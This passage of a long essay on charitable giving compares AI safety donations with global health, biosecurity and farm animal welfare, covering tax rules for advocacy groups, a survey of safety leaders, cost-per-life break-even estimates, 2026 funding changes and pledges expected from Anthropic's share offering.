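She could therefore give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group at the same cost to herself. The advocacy group is the better choice only if it does more than about 1.52 times as much good per dollar as the charity.

For smaller gifts, there may be no difference. If someone with an income of $3 million gives $15,000 and makes no other donations that year, the whole gift falls within the 0.5 percent, so it brings no federal deduction whichever group gets it. State taxes can still favor the charity, and the calculation differs for donors who give shares instead of cash.

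A factor of 1.52 is small compared with some claims about political giving. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on it, estimates that gifts to politicians and political committees do roughly five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The appeal repeats this estimate, which its author had not checked. If the estimate were right, tax would hardly affect the decision, but the failure of the $15 million campaign for Bores is a reason to be careful with such estimates.

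### Advocacy groups that are also charities

The appeal's author searched the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's AI fund listed for 2025 and found only three for policy work. A commenter named five more of over $1 million each, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The author admitted that searching for the word "policy" was unreliable, but replied that all five groups seemed to be 501(c)(3)s, which can do only limited lobbying. So Coefficient Giving pays for more policy work than the appeal suggested, but these grants don't show that it pays for much lobbying.

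Another commenter thought the difference between research and advocacy mattered more than legal form, and the author agreed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Palisade Research and PauseAI US are all 501(c)(3)s that try to change what the public or politicians think. The commenter thought all of them except perhaps MIRI were short of money, because most big funders dislike this kind of advocacy. A donor can therefore support neglected advocacy and still take the tax deduction.

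Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. It organises protests and letter-writing campaigns, including one against a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation, and it had no support from grantmakers. His favourite 501(c)(4), ControlAI, campaigns to prevent extinction and has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries. But when the appeal came out, ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more, so most people couldn't give to it directly.

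A shortage of jobs for experienced lobbyists would also suggest that advocacy lacks money. One commenter in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience had seen only one or two suitable AI safety roles in the previous six to twelve months. This is a single job search in one country, but it points to a shortage of jobs, rather than the shortage of candidates Coefficient Giving has faced when hiring grantmakers.

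### What 59 safety leaders would fund

People who lead safety organisations also tend to think that advocacy needs more resources. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, and published the answers of 59 who agreed to share them. When asked to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14.

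Respondents also rated whether each type of risk should get more or fewer resources, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, had the highest average, +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern, averaged −0.14. Respondents who thought AI would probably be able to do most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected this later wanted less.

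These numbers are hard to interpret because respondents may have understood the question differently. One critic guessed that some had assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one risk meant less for another, while others had voted for more of everything. Respondents' comments support this. One thought all the issues deserved much more support, so they answered according to which seemed most neglected. Another said the answer depended on who was giving the money and how.

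"Resources" also includes people. Attendees broadly agreed in their memos for the meeting that the field was shorter of talent than of money, so those who voted for advocacy may have wanted more good advocates rather than more money. The survey also came before most of the 2026 election spending, so some respondents might now give advocacy a lower priority.

The critic also objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for their views. The organisers replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. Even so, the respondents' careers depend on AI safety, and notably few of them asked for more technical research.

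### Power, AI welfare, animals and Asia

AI-enabled human takeover may have ranked so high because alignment doesn't prevent it. An AI system that follows its owner's instructions perfectly could also help that owner set up a permanent dictatorship. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill argued that concentration of power, AI-driven persuasion and the welfare of AI systems needed more work. Of these, research on AI welfare depends most on an uncertain assumption. It is valuable mainly if some systems have, or may come to have, experiences that matter morally, whereas a dictator could misuse a system that has none.

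A few funders have begun to cover these subjects. The GTR AI Safety Fund supports work on concentration of power, Macroscopic includes AI welfare, and Longview has a private fund for "digital minds", though it doesn't publish how much that fund gives. These areas are probably small enough for one good project to make a noticeable difference, but a donor can do little unless someone has a promising project to fund.

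Dickens makes a numerical argument for work on how AI will affect animals. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that an AI system aligned with human wishes will be good for animals. That leaves a 20 percent chance that it won't be, yet this work receives much less than 20 percent of what AI safety receives. If the good done by another dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent, the next dollar should do more good in this work than in AI safety.

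The conclusion depends on the risk of misaligned AI. Dickens puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent, which leaves a 10 percent chance that people survive and animals fare badly. If the two outcomes were equally bad and equally easy to prevent, work for animals would deserve a fifth as much money as AI safety. On the same assumptions, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent would put the chance of the bad outcome for animals at 18 percent, and should want to spend nearly twice as much on preventing it as on AI safety.

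"Equally easy to prevent" is the weakest assumption. Groups such as Compassion in Machine Learning try to make language models more considerate towards animals, but nobody knows whether the effect would last in much more powerful systems. Dickens himself chose to fund efforts to pause AI development. He considered his preferred advocacy groups at least as neglected, and a pause would also give people more time to work on animal welfare.

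Some funding gaps are regional, including the one in Asia. Work there matters because a law passed in Washington can't directly control how a Chinese company trains a model. The funder Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027, though it also funds work in Europe. An American donor without contacts in China or Singapore would probably find it hard to judge projects there and would do better to rely on a specialist funder like Astralis.

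### Oversight by people with no stake in AI

Public First Action has much more money than other safety lobbying groups, but it isn't very independent of AI companies. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's money on elections. That condition may have little effect, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and save other donors' gifts for campaigns.

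Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, and a group it supports can still do useful work. But the group would be in a difficult position if the best rule hurt Anthropic in particular.

Some funders want more independent oversight of AI companies. Astralis, which refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, is looking into funding it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million, at least $5 million of it from Tallinn, for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Under independent supervision, the companies would help check each other for security problems before a model's release. They have a motive to find their rivals' weaknesses, and the supervisors could stop them from agreeing to go easy on each other.

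Small donors can also have a stake in AI without thinking about it, because anyone with savings in an American stock index fund owns part of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. A commenter on Dickens's post who had most of their money in such shares admitted to sometimes rooting for the AI boom out of self-interest.

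## How does a gift to AI safety compare with one to global health, animal welfare or biosecurity?

A donor may accept that AI safety needs more money, find a good group that is short of it, and still do more good by buying mosquito nets. To compare the two she needs a common unit, and the simplest is the number of lives each gift saves on average:

expected lives saved = dollars given × fall in risk per dollar × people at stake × share of the effect that is additional

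The last term allows for displacement, and is 1 if nobody else would have paid for the work.

### The break-even point

Suppose, for illustration, that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and that none of the work would have happened anyway. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would save 200,000 lives with the same money. The AI work would therefore match the charity if it lowered the risk by only 0.0025 percentage points.

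GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) provides estimates to replace the $5,000 figure. Saving a life costs about $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash that encourages parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. With these estimates, the break-even point is between 0.23 and 0.36 basis points per $1 billion. The table shows the results if the AI work is ten or a hundred times less effective than in the first example.

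| Use of $1 million | Lives saved if all of the effect is additional | Lives saved if half is |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 1 basis point per $1bn | 800 | 400 |
| AI safety, 0.1 basis points per $1bn | 80 | 40 |
| AI safety, 0.01 basis points per $1bn | 8 | 4 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 180 to 290 | – |

The ranking reverses if the first guess about the effect of AI safety spending was ten times too optimistic, and nobody knows that effect to within a factor of ten.

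The break-even point is more plausible if the risk is larger. A donor who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate of the chance of extinction has to believe that $1 billion would remove about 1/150 of the risk. A donor who puts the chance at 10 percent has to believe that it would remove only 1/4,000.

Counting years of life instead of lives favours the health charities. A child saved from dying of malaria might live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has perhaps 40 left. To match the health charities, the AI work would therefore have to lower the risk by 1.5 times as much as it would if we counted lives.

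AI safety spending can also pass a government's cost-benefit test and still save fewer lives per dollar than a health charity. If doubling donors' spending for ten years lowers the risk by one basis point, as in the earlier invented example, the next dollar saves lives worldwide at about $16,000 each. That is far below the $10 million at which a government might value a life, but three to five times what GiveWell's top charities need to save one.

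### What does a basis point cost?

Few people have tried to put a price on reducing the risk. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) asked members of effective altruism how much their movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. The answers cover every kind of existential risk, including outcomes that leave people alive but ruin humanity's prospects. The costs per life in the table are calculated as if every existential catastrophe meant extinction.

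| Price of one basis point | Cost per life, with 8 billion people | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| $34m to $340m | $43 to $425 | A guess that one fund's grants did 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants |
| $100m, or $300m for urgent work | $125 to $375 | Changing opinions about one unnamed project, with adjustments |
| $1bn | $1,250 | A gut estimate |
| $3.5bn | $4,400 | 7 billion people multiplied by $5,000 per life |
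| $20bn | $25,000 | A study of faster responses to new pathogens |

The highest price is nearly 600 times the lowest, but the prices don't all measure the same thing. The three in the middle are amounts people would be willing to pay. One of them, $3.5 billion, is the break-even point for a charity that saves a life for $5,000, and it doesn't measure what AI safety work achieves.

The lowest price is no better as evidence. The commenter who calculated it started from Benjamin Todd's expectation that the Long-Term Future Fund was 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund, and worked out what a basis point would have to cost for that to be true. The commenter called this a "wrong method". The result can't be used to show that AI safety beats global health, because the calculation starts by assuming that advantage.

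The $20 billion figure comes from an interview with Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and is based on a study of pandemics rather than AI. Open Philanthropy meant it as a cautious estimate for work that could absorb a lot of money, and thought work on AI was more cost-effective.

In 2022, the person who had asked the question warned that the answers of $100 million to $1 billion were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". By then, the asker thought there were more reasons to raise the price than to lower it, and worried that people would repeat the figures until they seemed well established. The figures also predate most of the growth in AI safety funding.

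### Health trials and guesses about catastrophe

The evidence for GiveWell's programmes begins with experiments. For vitamin A supplements, GiveWell cites 11 large randomised trials, which together suggest that the supplements prevent about a fifth of child deaths. Suppose, as a made-up example, that supplements cost $2 a year per child and that 2 in every 1,000 children would otherwise die that year. Treating 1,000 children would cost $2,000 and save 0.4 lives on average, or one life per $5,000. An evaluator can check each number in such an estimate separately.

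The result is still uncertain. GiveWell estimates that it takes $1,000 to $8,500 to save a life with vitamin A, depending on the place, and its staff say the case is much less straightforward than it first seems. GiveWell (2026) calls all its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and advises readers not to take them literally. It recently concluded from new research that cash transfers to poor households from the charity GiveDirectly do three to four times as much good as it had thought.

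Estimates are less reliable for projects that have not been tested in trials. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how it and GiveWell compared their methods by assessing some of each other's grants. On GiveWell's grants, mostly for well-tested health programmes, Coefficient Giving's estimates were on average 11 percent higher than GiveWell's. On Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of them for policy work and scientific research, its estimates were about three times GiveWell's. Even experienced researchers judging work on the same broad subject disagreed this much when they had to guess whether a policy campaign would succeed.

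Estimating the value of a gift to AI safety requires much more guesswork. A grantmaker can find out whether a company adopted a safety technique, but not whether the technique prevented human extinction, since nobody can compare worlds with and without the grant. She has to estimate how likely the danger is, how likely the technique is to matter and how likely it is that nobody else would have invented it. If each of these estimates is three times too high, multiplying them makes her final answer 27 times too high.

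Rethink Priorities, a research institute, has tried to handle this uncertainty with a model that covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges the user considers plausible. Rethink Priorities (2023) found that much of a project's expected value comes from unlikely combinations of extreme inputs, even for fairly simple short-term projects.

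Suppose an AI safety programme has a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by 100 basis points per $1 billion, and otherwise achieves nothing. The average reduction is one basis point per $1 billion, which makes the programme better than mosquito nets. But if the chance is actually 0.1 percent, the average is a tenth of that and the nets are better. People are poor at telling a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance for events that have never happened.

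A donor who picks the project with the highest estimate from a long list will tend to pick an overestimated one, and the error will usually be larger where the estimates are less certain. Estimates for AI safety are less certain than those for vitamin A, so she should reduce them by more before comparing the two, even though weak evidence doesn't prove that the effect is small.

### Counting future people

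These figures count only people alive now. If human extinction is also bad because it prevents future lives, the stakes are larger, and how much larger depends on how long humanity would otherwise last.

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, has shown with a simple model that a very dangerous present doesn't by itself make preventing extinction enormously valuable. Suppose each century in which humanity survives is equally valuable, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future, in centuries, is:

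(1 − r) ÷ r

If r, the risk that humanity is destroyed in any given century, is 20 percent, humanity can expect the value of 4 more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to 5. If r is 1 percent, removing this century's risk raises the expected value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because two effects cancel. A higher risk gives a donor more danger to remove now, but it also makes humanity more likely to be destroyed by something else later.

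To conclude that the benefit is vast, a donor has to believe that the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall very low and stay there. This could happen if humanity learned to control advanced AI permanently. But believing that AI is dangerous now is no reason to expect the danger to pass.

In Thorstad's model, counting future people still has a large effect on the ranking. If the population stays at 8 billion and living people have 40 years left on average, their remaining lives are worth 0.4 centuries. With a constant risk of 20 percent per century, getting through this century is worth 5 centuries, including this one, so counting future people makes AI safety about 12 times as valuable. If the risk falls to 0.1 percent per century after this one, counting them makes it 2,500 times as valuable.

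| Risk in later centuries | Value of AI safety compared with counting only living people | Equivalent cost per life at 0.01 basis points per $1bn |
|---|---|---|
| Future people don't count | 1 | $125,000 |
| 20% in every century | 12.5 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% after this century | 2,500 | $50 |

If AI safety work lowers the risk by only 0.01 basis points per $1 billion, it does less good per dollar than GiveWell's charities in the first two rows and far more in the third. At 0.1 basis points, it also does more good in the second row. The time of perils assumption therefore matters most to donors who think AI safety work achieves very little per dollar.

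A donor who discounts future lives gets a smaller multiple. One answer in the 2021 exchange assumed a steady population of 10 billion and a value of $10,000 for each person per year. Lowering the risk by one basis point would then be worth $333 billion if the future counts for 3 percent less each year, and $100 trillion if it counts for 0.01 percent less. Another commenter objected that a steady population is unrealistic. Counting animals or other beings could widen the range further. *Thresholds 1* compares six estimates of how many beings extinction would destroy, and finds an enormous range that depends partly on which beings matter morally.

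### Long shots and mixed moral views

Even on the optimistic assumption that $1 billion of AI safety spending reduces the risk of extinction by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), a $1 million gift has only a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction. The same gift to GiveWell's top charities will almost certainly save lives. Some people think it is unreasonable to give up a near certainty for such a small chance, however much is at stake. They fear a "Pascal's mugging", in which anyone can win an argument by promising a reward large enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

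*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* replies that people often act sensibly on chances of about one in a million. Safety engineers work to prevent accidents that unlikely. A voter has a similarly small chance of deciding a national election, but voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects millions of people. On the optimistic assumption, a $10 million gift to AI safety would also have about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

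This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore all small probabilities. Many donors together might also lower the risk noticeably, and it would be strange if each of them had a good reason to stop giving. But the voter knows how votes decide an election and can estimate the odds from polls and past results. The donor's 1 in 10 million is a guess, so she can accept small chances in general and still distrust this estimate.

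Disliking risk can favour either AI safety or global health. A donor who most wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world has a reason to give to AI safety, while one who most wants to avoid achieving nothing should prefer health charities. Some safety projects might also backfire, for example by helping companies build more capable AI. Researchers at Rethink Priorities note that a very cautious donor who cares even slightly about the distant future might therefore avoid some funds that work on catastrophic risks, because the harm could be permanent.

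Many donors are also unsure which moral view is right. Suppose a donor is 60 percent confident that only living people matter and 40 percent confident that future people matter equally. Suppose also that AI safety does 0.3 units of good per dollar on the first view and 1,000 on the second, while global health does 1 on both. If she weights each figure by her confidence in that view and adds the results, AI safety scores about 400 and global health scores 1, so AI safety gets all her money. If she instead divides her budget between the views in proportion to her confidence, AI safety gets 40 percent. With the first method, the view with the largest numbers determines the result almost regardless of how likely it is. Dividing the budget avoids this but ignores how much more is at stake on one view than on the other.

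In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund that tries to deal with all these disagreements. Its model covers 14 moral outlooks, five of which ignore everything more than 100 years away, and averages the results of nine methods for combining them. According to a commenter on the announcement, the model allocated about 46 percent of a $200 million budget to animal welfare. The fund has begun to follow the model's recommendations, though on a much smaller scale. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed just over $700,000.

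The model helps show where people disagree, but its percentages aren't measurements. It largely assumes a time of perils, which Rethink Priorities admits may be wrong. It also leaves out political giving for legal reasons, so it can't assess the 501(c)(4) groups that many AI safety leaders want to see grow. Rethink Priorities had not yet assessed the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Astralis or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but intends to consider them.

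### The funding bars fell in 2026

Global health, like AI safety, has been attracting new money. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and in July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). That is about as much as it expects to give to AI safety this year, and ten times the $100 million that GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) records from it for 2025. Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge.

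Both organisations lowered their funding bars when they had more money to spend. GiveWell's went from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. The benchmark is the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only the extra goods and services that person can buy.

Coefficient Giving uses a different scale for global health and wellbeing, which compares grants with giving money to a much richer person. A grant scores 1,000 if each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or if it buys a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient Giving lowered its bar from about 2,000 to about 1,000, so it will now pay $100 for a healthy year instead of $50. The bar was also about 1,000 in 2022 and 2023.

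Coefficient Giving treats 1,000 on its cost-effectiveness scale as equal to about 4.5 on GiveWell's. By that conversion, GiveWell's last dollar still does about a third more good than the last dollar Coefficient Giving spends on global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving says it will consider raising its bar or giving GiveWell more if the gap remains. It doesn't use this scale to compare health grants with AI safety grants, so giving similar sums to each doesn't mean it thinks the next dollar would do equal good in both.

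The lower bars make little difference to the comparison with AI safety. A commenter in the 2021 exchange used GiveWell's estimate that $4,250 given to a charity at 8 times the benchmark does as much good as saving a young child's life. If that still holds, a programme at 6 times the benchmark needs about $5,700 to do the same good, and AI safety breaks even at 0.22 basis points per $1 billion. Extra funding may have lowered the value of the next dollar more in AI safety than at GiveWell. If returns are logarithmic and opportunities haven't changed, the 2.5-fold growth in AI safety donations since 2025 cuts that value by 60 percent, compared with 25 percent at GiveWell.

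After GiveWell received a $1 billion commitment, some of its donors wondered whether they should give elsewhere. A commenter on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026) suggested that the gift would cover most or all of GiveWell's grants in 2026, so other donors could use their money elsewhere. Another replied that this assumes GiveWell wouldn't make more grants if it had more money. The second commenter is probably right. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell sets its bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, and that lowering the bar to six times its benchmark may lead to about $90 million of grants this year that it wouldn't otherwise have made. An extra gift lets GiveWell lower the bar slightly further and fund more grants, so the gift does about six times as much good as the benchmark.

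The gift may take some time to reach anyone, though. GiveWell tries to begin each year with enough money for all of that year's grants, and in 2025 it nearly did. Much of what donors give now will therefore probably pay for grants in 2027. GiveWell expects to grant over $1 billion outside malaria that year, and aims to provide at least $2.5 billion for malaria between 2027 and 2032.

### Do short AI timelines make other causes pointless?

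Researchers at Rethink Priorities have argued against three reasons for thinking other charitable work is pointless if transformative AI is only a few years away: that AI will solve the world's problems, that it will kill everyone, or that it will change the world so much that today's plans become useless.

The researchers point out that an AI system might design a malaria vaccine, but somebody still has to make and deliver it. Effective HIV drugs already exist, and political decisions still stop people from getting them. Even if AI ends malaria in five years, that won't help a child who dies of it this winter. The researchers also recall Bertrand Russell's prediction in 1951 that the century would end with human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a world government. Nuclear weapons were as dangerous as he thought, but ordinary politics carried on.

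Global health programmes that work quickly can still be good value even if AI might soon kill everyone. If the chance of that happening within the next few years is 10 percent, a child saved by a mosquito net has a 90 percent chance of a normal life. The cost of saving a child who goes on to live a normal life then rises from $5,500 to about $6,100. Even with a 50 percent chance of extinction, it is only $11,000. The prospect of extinction within a few years weakens the case much more for slower projects, such as a research programme that might produce a vaccine in 15 years.

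Coefficient Giving even treats short AI timelines as a reason to give to global health sooner. If AI goes well, the world could become so rich that poor people need much less help from donors, and money a foundation had saved for them would do less good.

Critics of the Rethink Priorities researchers pointed out that AI safety can be more important than other causes even if those causes are still worth funding. The researchers agreed that whether it is more important was a separate question, which they hadn't tried to answer. A 10 percent chance of extinction lowers the value of a mosquito net by only a tenth, but it also means AI safety work has 10 percentage points of risk that it might reduce. A donor still has to estimate how much of that risk her money would remove.

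Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund accounts for AI timelines by reducing the estimated cost-effectiveness of everything except AI work by 40 percent. A staff member chose this figure after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. Raising the reduction to 90 percent barely increases the model's allocation to AI safety, which the staff member attributes partly to diminishing returns and to moral outlooks that avoid long shots. The fund's overall split therefore offers little guidance to a donor who expects transformative AI soon and has no objection to long shots. She would do better to enter her own assumptions.

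### Biosecurity

Funding for biosecurity, the effort to prevent and withstand dangerous outbreaks, has also grown sharply. Coefficient Giving gave it $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. It committed more than five times as much to AI safety in both 2024 and 2025. Suppose returns in both fields are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. At a funding ratio of five to one, the next dollar then does equal good in each field if a doubling in biosecurity does about a fifth as much good as a doubling in AI safety. These figures cover only one funder, and governments have their own reasons to prepare for pandemics.

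The evidence for biosecurity is better than for AI safety in some ways. Researchers can measure how well a mask filters particles or test a vaccine in a trial, and past pandemics show how quickly a disease can spread. But none of this measures how much a project lowers the chance that an engineered pathogen destroys humanity, so anyone comparing biosecurity with mosquito nets on that basis has to guess, as they would with AI safety.

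Biosecurity can also save many lives when there is no threat of extinction. The estimate for faster responses to new pathogens is $20 billion per basis point, or $25,000 per life. If the same $20 billion also had a 1 in 10 chance of halving the deaths from an ordinary pandemic that would otherwise kill 10 million people, it would save another 500,000 lives on average and bring the cost down to about $15,000 per life. These numbers are invented, but research on AI systems' hidden goals can't offer this extra benefit.

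AI could make pathogens easier to design, which makes some biosecurity work more valuable. Rethink Priorities currently applies the same 40 percent reduction to biosecurity as to other causes, but its staff say they might treat biosecurity differently in future. They give the example of making protective equipment more widely available, which would help in a pandemic whether or not someone had used AI to start it. A donor who worries about AI but can't judge technical safety research may find such a project easier to assess.

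### Farm animals

Whether farm animal welfare beats the other causes depends mainly on how much an animal's experiences count compared with a person's. Suppose $1,000 of campaigning spares 5,000 hens one year each in a cage, and that this benefits each hen a tenth as much as a year of healthy life would. That equals 500 healthy hen-years. At Coefficient Giving's bar, $1,000 buys 10 healthy years for people, so the campaign does more good only if a year of a hen's life counts for more than 2 percent of a year of a person's.

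Nobody has a reliable way to find that percentage. Rethink Priorities' online quiz lets donors choose how much animals matter, and its lowest setting above zero counts a shrimp as 0.1 percent of a person. A commenter objected that if animals matter in proportion to their number of neurons, a shrimp counts for about a millionth of a person. Work to help shrimps would then be a thousand times less valuable than at that setting.

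The practical effects of animal campaigns are easier to check than those of AI safety work. An inspector can visit a farm and see whether hens are still in cages. Earlier research by Rethink Priorities found that campaigns against cages were cost-effective under nearly all the reasonable kinds of risk aversion it considered. The same commenter replied that changing what farms feed their hens could affect vast numbers of ants and termites in the soil, for better or worse. Rethink Priorities leaves out such indirect effects because it has no good way to estimate them.

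Farm animal welfare is probably also less crowded than AI safety. 80,000 Hours put spending against factory farming at under $100 million a year, but that figure is out of date, and Coefficient Giving is significantly increasing its grants in this area too. Rethink Priorities has received money from funders on both sides of this comparison, including the EA Animal Welfare Fund, Longview and Coefficient Giving. One of its staff advises the animal fund but takes no part in the fund's decisions about Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities' 46 percent for animals may be too high for a donor who thinks a hen counts for very little. For a donor who thinks a hen counts for a tenth as much as a person, though, the hypothetical campaign does five times as much good per dollar as a health grant at Coefficient Giving's bar.

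## Does the money expected from AI fortunes change what a donor should do today?

The best place to give could change within two years, because people who grew rich from AI have promised much of their wealth to charity. Anthropic, its founders and its employees have set aside or pledged shares worth about $250 billion at the company's November 2026 share offering price. AI safety donors expect to give $1.85 billion this year, and $250 billion would cover giving at that rate for more than a century. But the owners can't sell most of the shares yet, much of the promise isn't binding, and nobody has said how much will go to AI safety.

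### What Anthropic and its people have promised

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an offer price of $83. The company raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Before the offering, Anthropic put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The fund's purpose is research and other work that increases the benefits of AI for humanity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half.

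About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee who gives 1,000 shares therefore sends 4,000 to charity, worth $332,000 at the offer price. The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. They own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

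The table shows what these promises would be worth at three share prices. The figures are estimates that Canelakes (2026) collected in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, scaled with the share price.

| Source | At $73.85, the low in November | At $83, the offer price | At about $106, the price on 30 November | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $63bn | $70bn | $90bn | Anthropic has set no timetable for spending it |
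| Employees' pledges | $18bn | $20bn | $26bn | Employees may not carry them out |
| Company's match | $41bn | $46bn | $59bn | It depends on employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledges | $100bn | $112bn | $143bn | Founders can withdraw them |
| **Sum of the rows** | **$222bn** | **$248bn** | **$318bn** | |

Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 IPO price for the first time on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), but had risen to about $106 by 30 November (*Anthropic-Aktie*, 2026). The rise from the low to that price is worth $96 billion to charity, or 52 times what donors expect to give to AI safety this year. The founders' pledge was worth about $32 billion more at the IPO price than *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had estimated in late October, although the founders had promised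 nothing more in the meantime.

### How much of it can donors count on?

The founders' pledge is the largest item in the table and the least certain. In its filing for the offering, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. The company's match is more certain, because Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations on pledges employees made before 30 September. It also reported a large non-cash expense, which Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, connects to its charitable giving.

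Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 for most of theirs, though they can sell up to 29 percent earlier. Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

Anthropic has already named recipients or purposes for about $400 million:

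- $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs
- $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI
- $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area

None of this is AI safety in the sense used here. The $40 million that Anthropic has given Public First Action, which lobbies for AI rules, comes much closer.

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake in OpenAI, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, so its money doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. If it spent 1 percent of the stake's value on AI safety each year, it would nearly match all the donors' expected giving for 2026. It has shown no sign of planning to, and its grants so far cover many other subjects. The stake's value is harder to check than Anthropic's because OpenAI hasn't yet listed its shares.

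Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the two companies' offerings would create $370 billion of charitable assets. If donors spent 10 percent of that each year, they would give about $37 billion. Smith asked Alexander Berger, head of Coefficient Giving, how much of this would pass through his organisation. Berger replied that he had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

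To triple AI safety funding, the new donors would have to add $3.7 billion a year. If they spent a tenth of the promised money each year, that would be 15 percent of what all of Anthropic's promises would provide at the offer price, or 56 percent if only the employees' shares and the company's match were available. Either percentage is possible. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism. However, Anthropic has 5,300 staff, and only "more than 60" current and former employees have signed a well-known pledge to give away 10 percent of their income, according to Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI*.

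### Give now, give elsewhere or wait

Coefficient Giving argues for giving now. It thinks a dollar today is worth more than one in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. It admits that nobody knows how much new money will come or when, but it wants AI safety groups to be large enough to use the money well if it comes. It has therefore started Project Tailwind to look for people who could found ambitious new safety organisations, many of whom it thinks now work at AI companies.

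Coefficient Giving is following its own advice. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, Berger said the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wants "to spend faster in response to these trends". It would have little reason to hurry if it expected its money to do more good in two years.

A donor could instead leave AI safety to the new money and give to something else. The appeal for lobbying donations discussed earlier is a milder version of this position, in which large funders pay for research and individuals pay for the advocacy those funders avoid. A donor who leaves AI safety entirely risks switching too early. Suppose a dollar does 1.5 units of good in AI safety today and 1 in global health, and that in two years new money will have cut these to 0.5 and 0.8. The donor should give to AI safety this year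 and to global health in 2028.

This example assumes the AI safety project can't be delayed. If an Anthropic employee would fund the same project in 2028, the donor's gift only lets it start two years earlier. That may be worth a lot for a new research group, which can spend those years recruiting, but less for a report that would be just as useful later.

The remaining option is to save the money and wait to decide until the new donors have shown what they will do. Few of the people preparing for the new money recommend this, but some of the new donors may do it by default. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thinks AI donors will feel more urgency. Adam Nash, whose company runs donor-advised funds, also expects them to give sooner than earlier generations did, though his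 company benefits when they open accounts.

### What would a saved dollar buy in two years?

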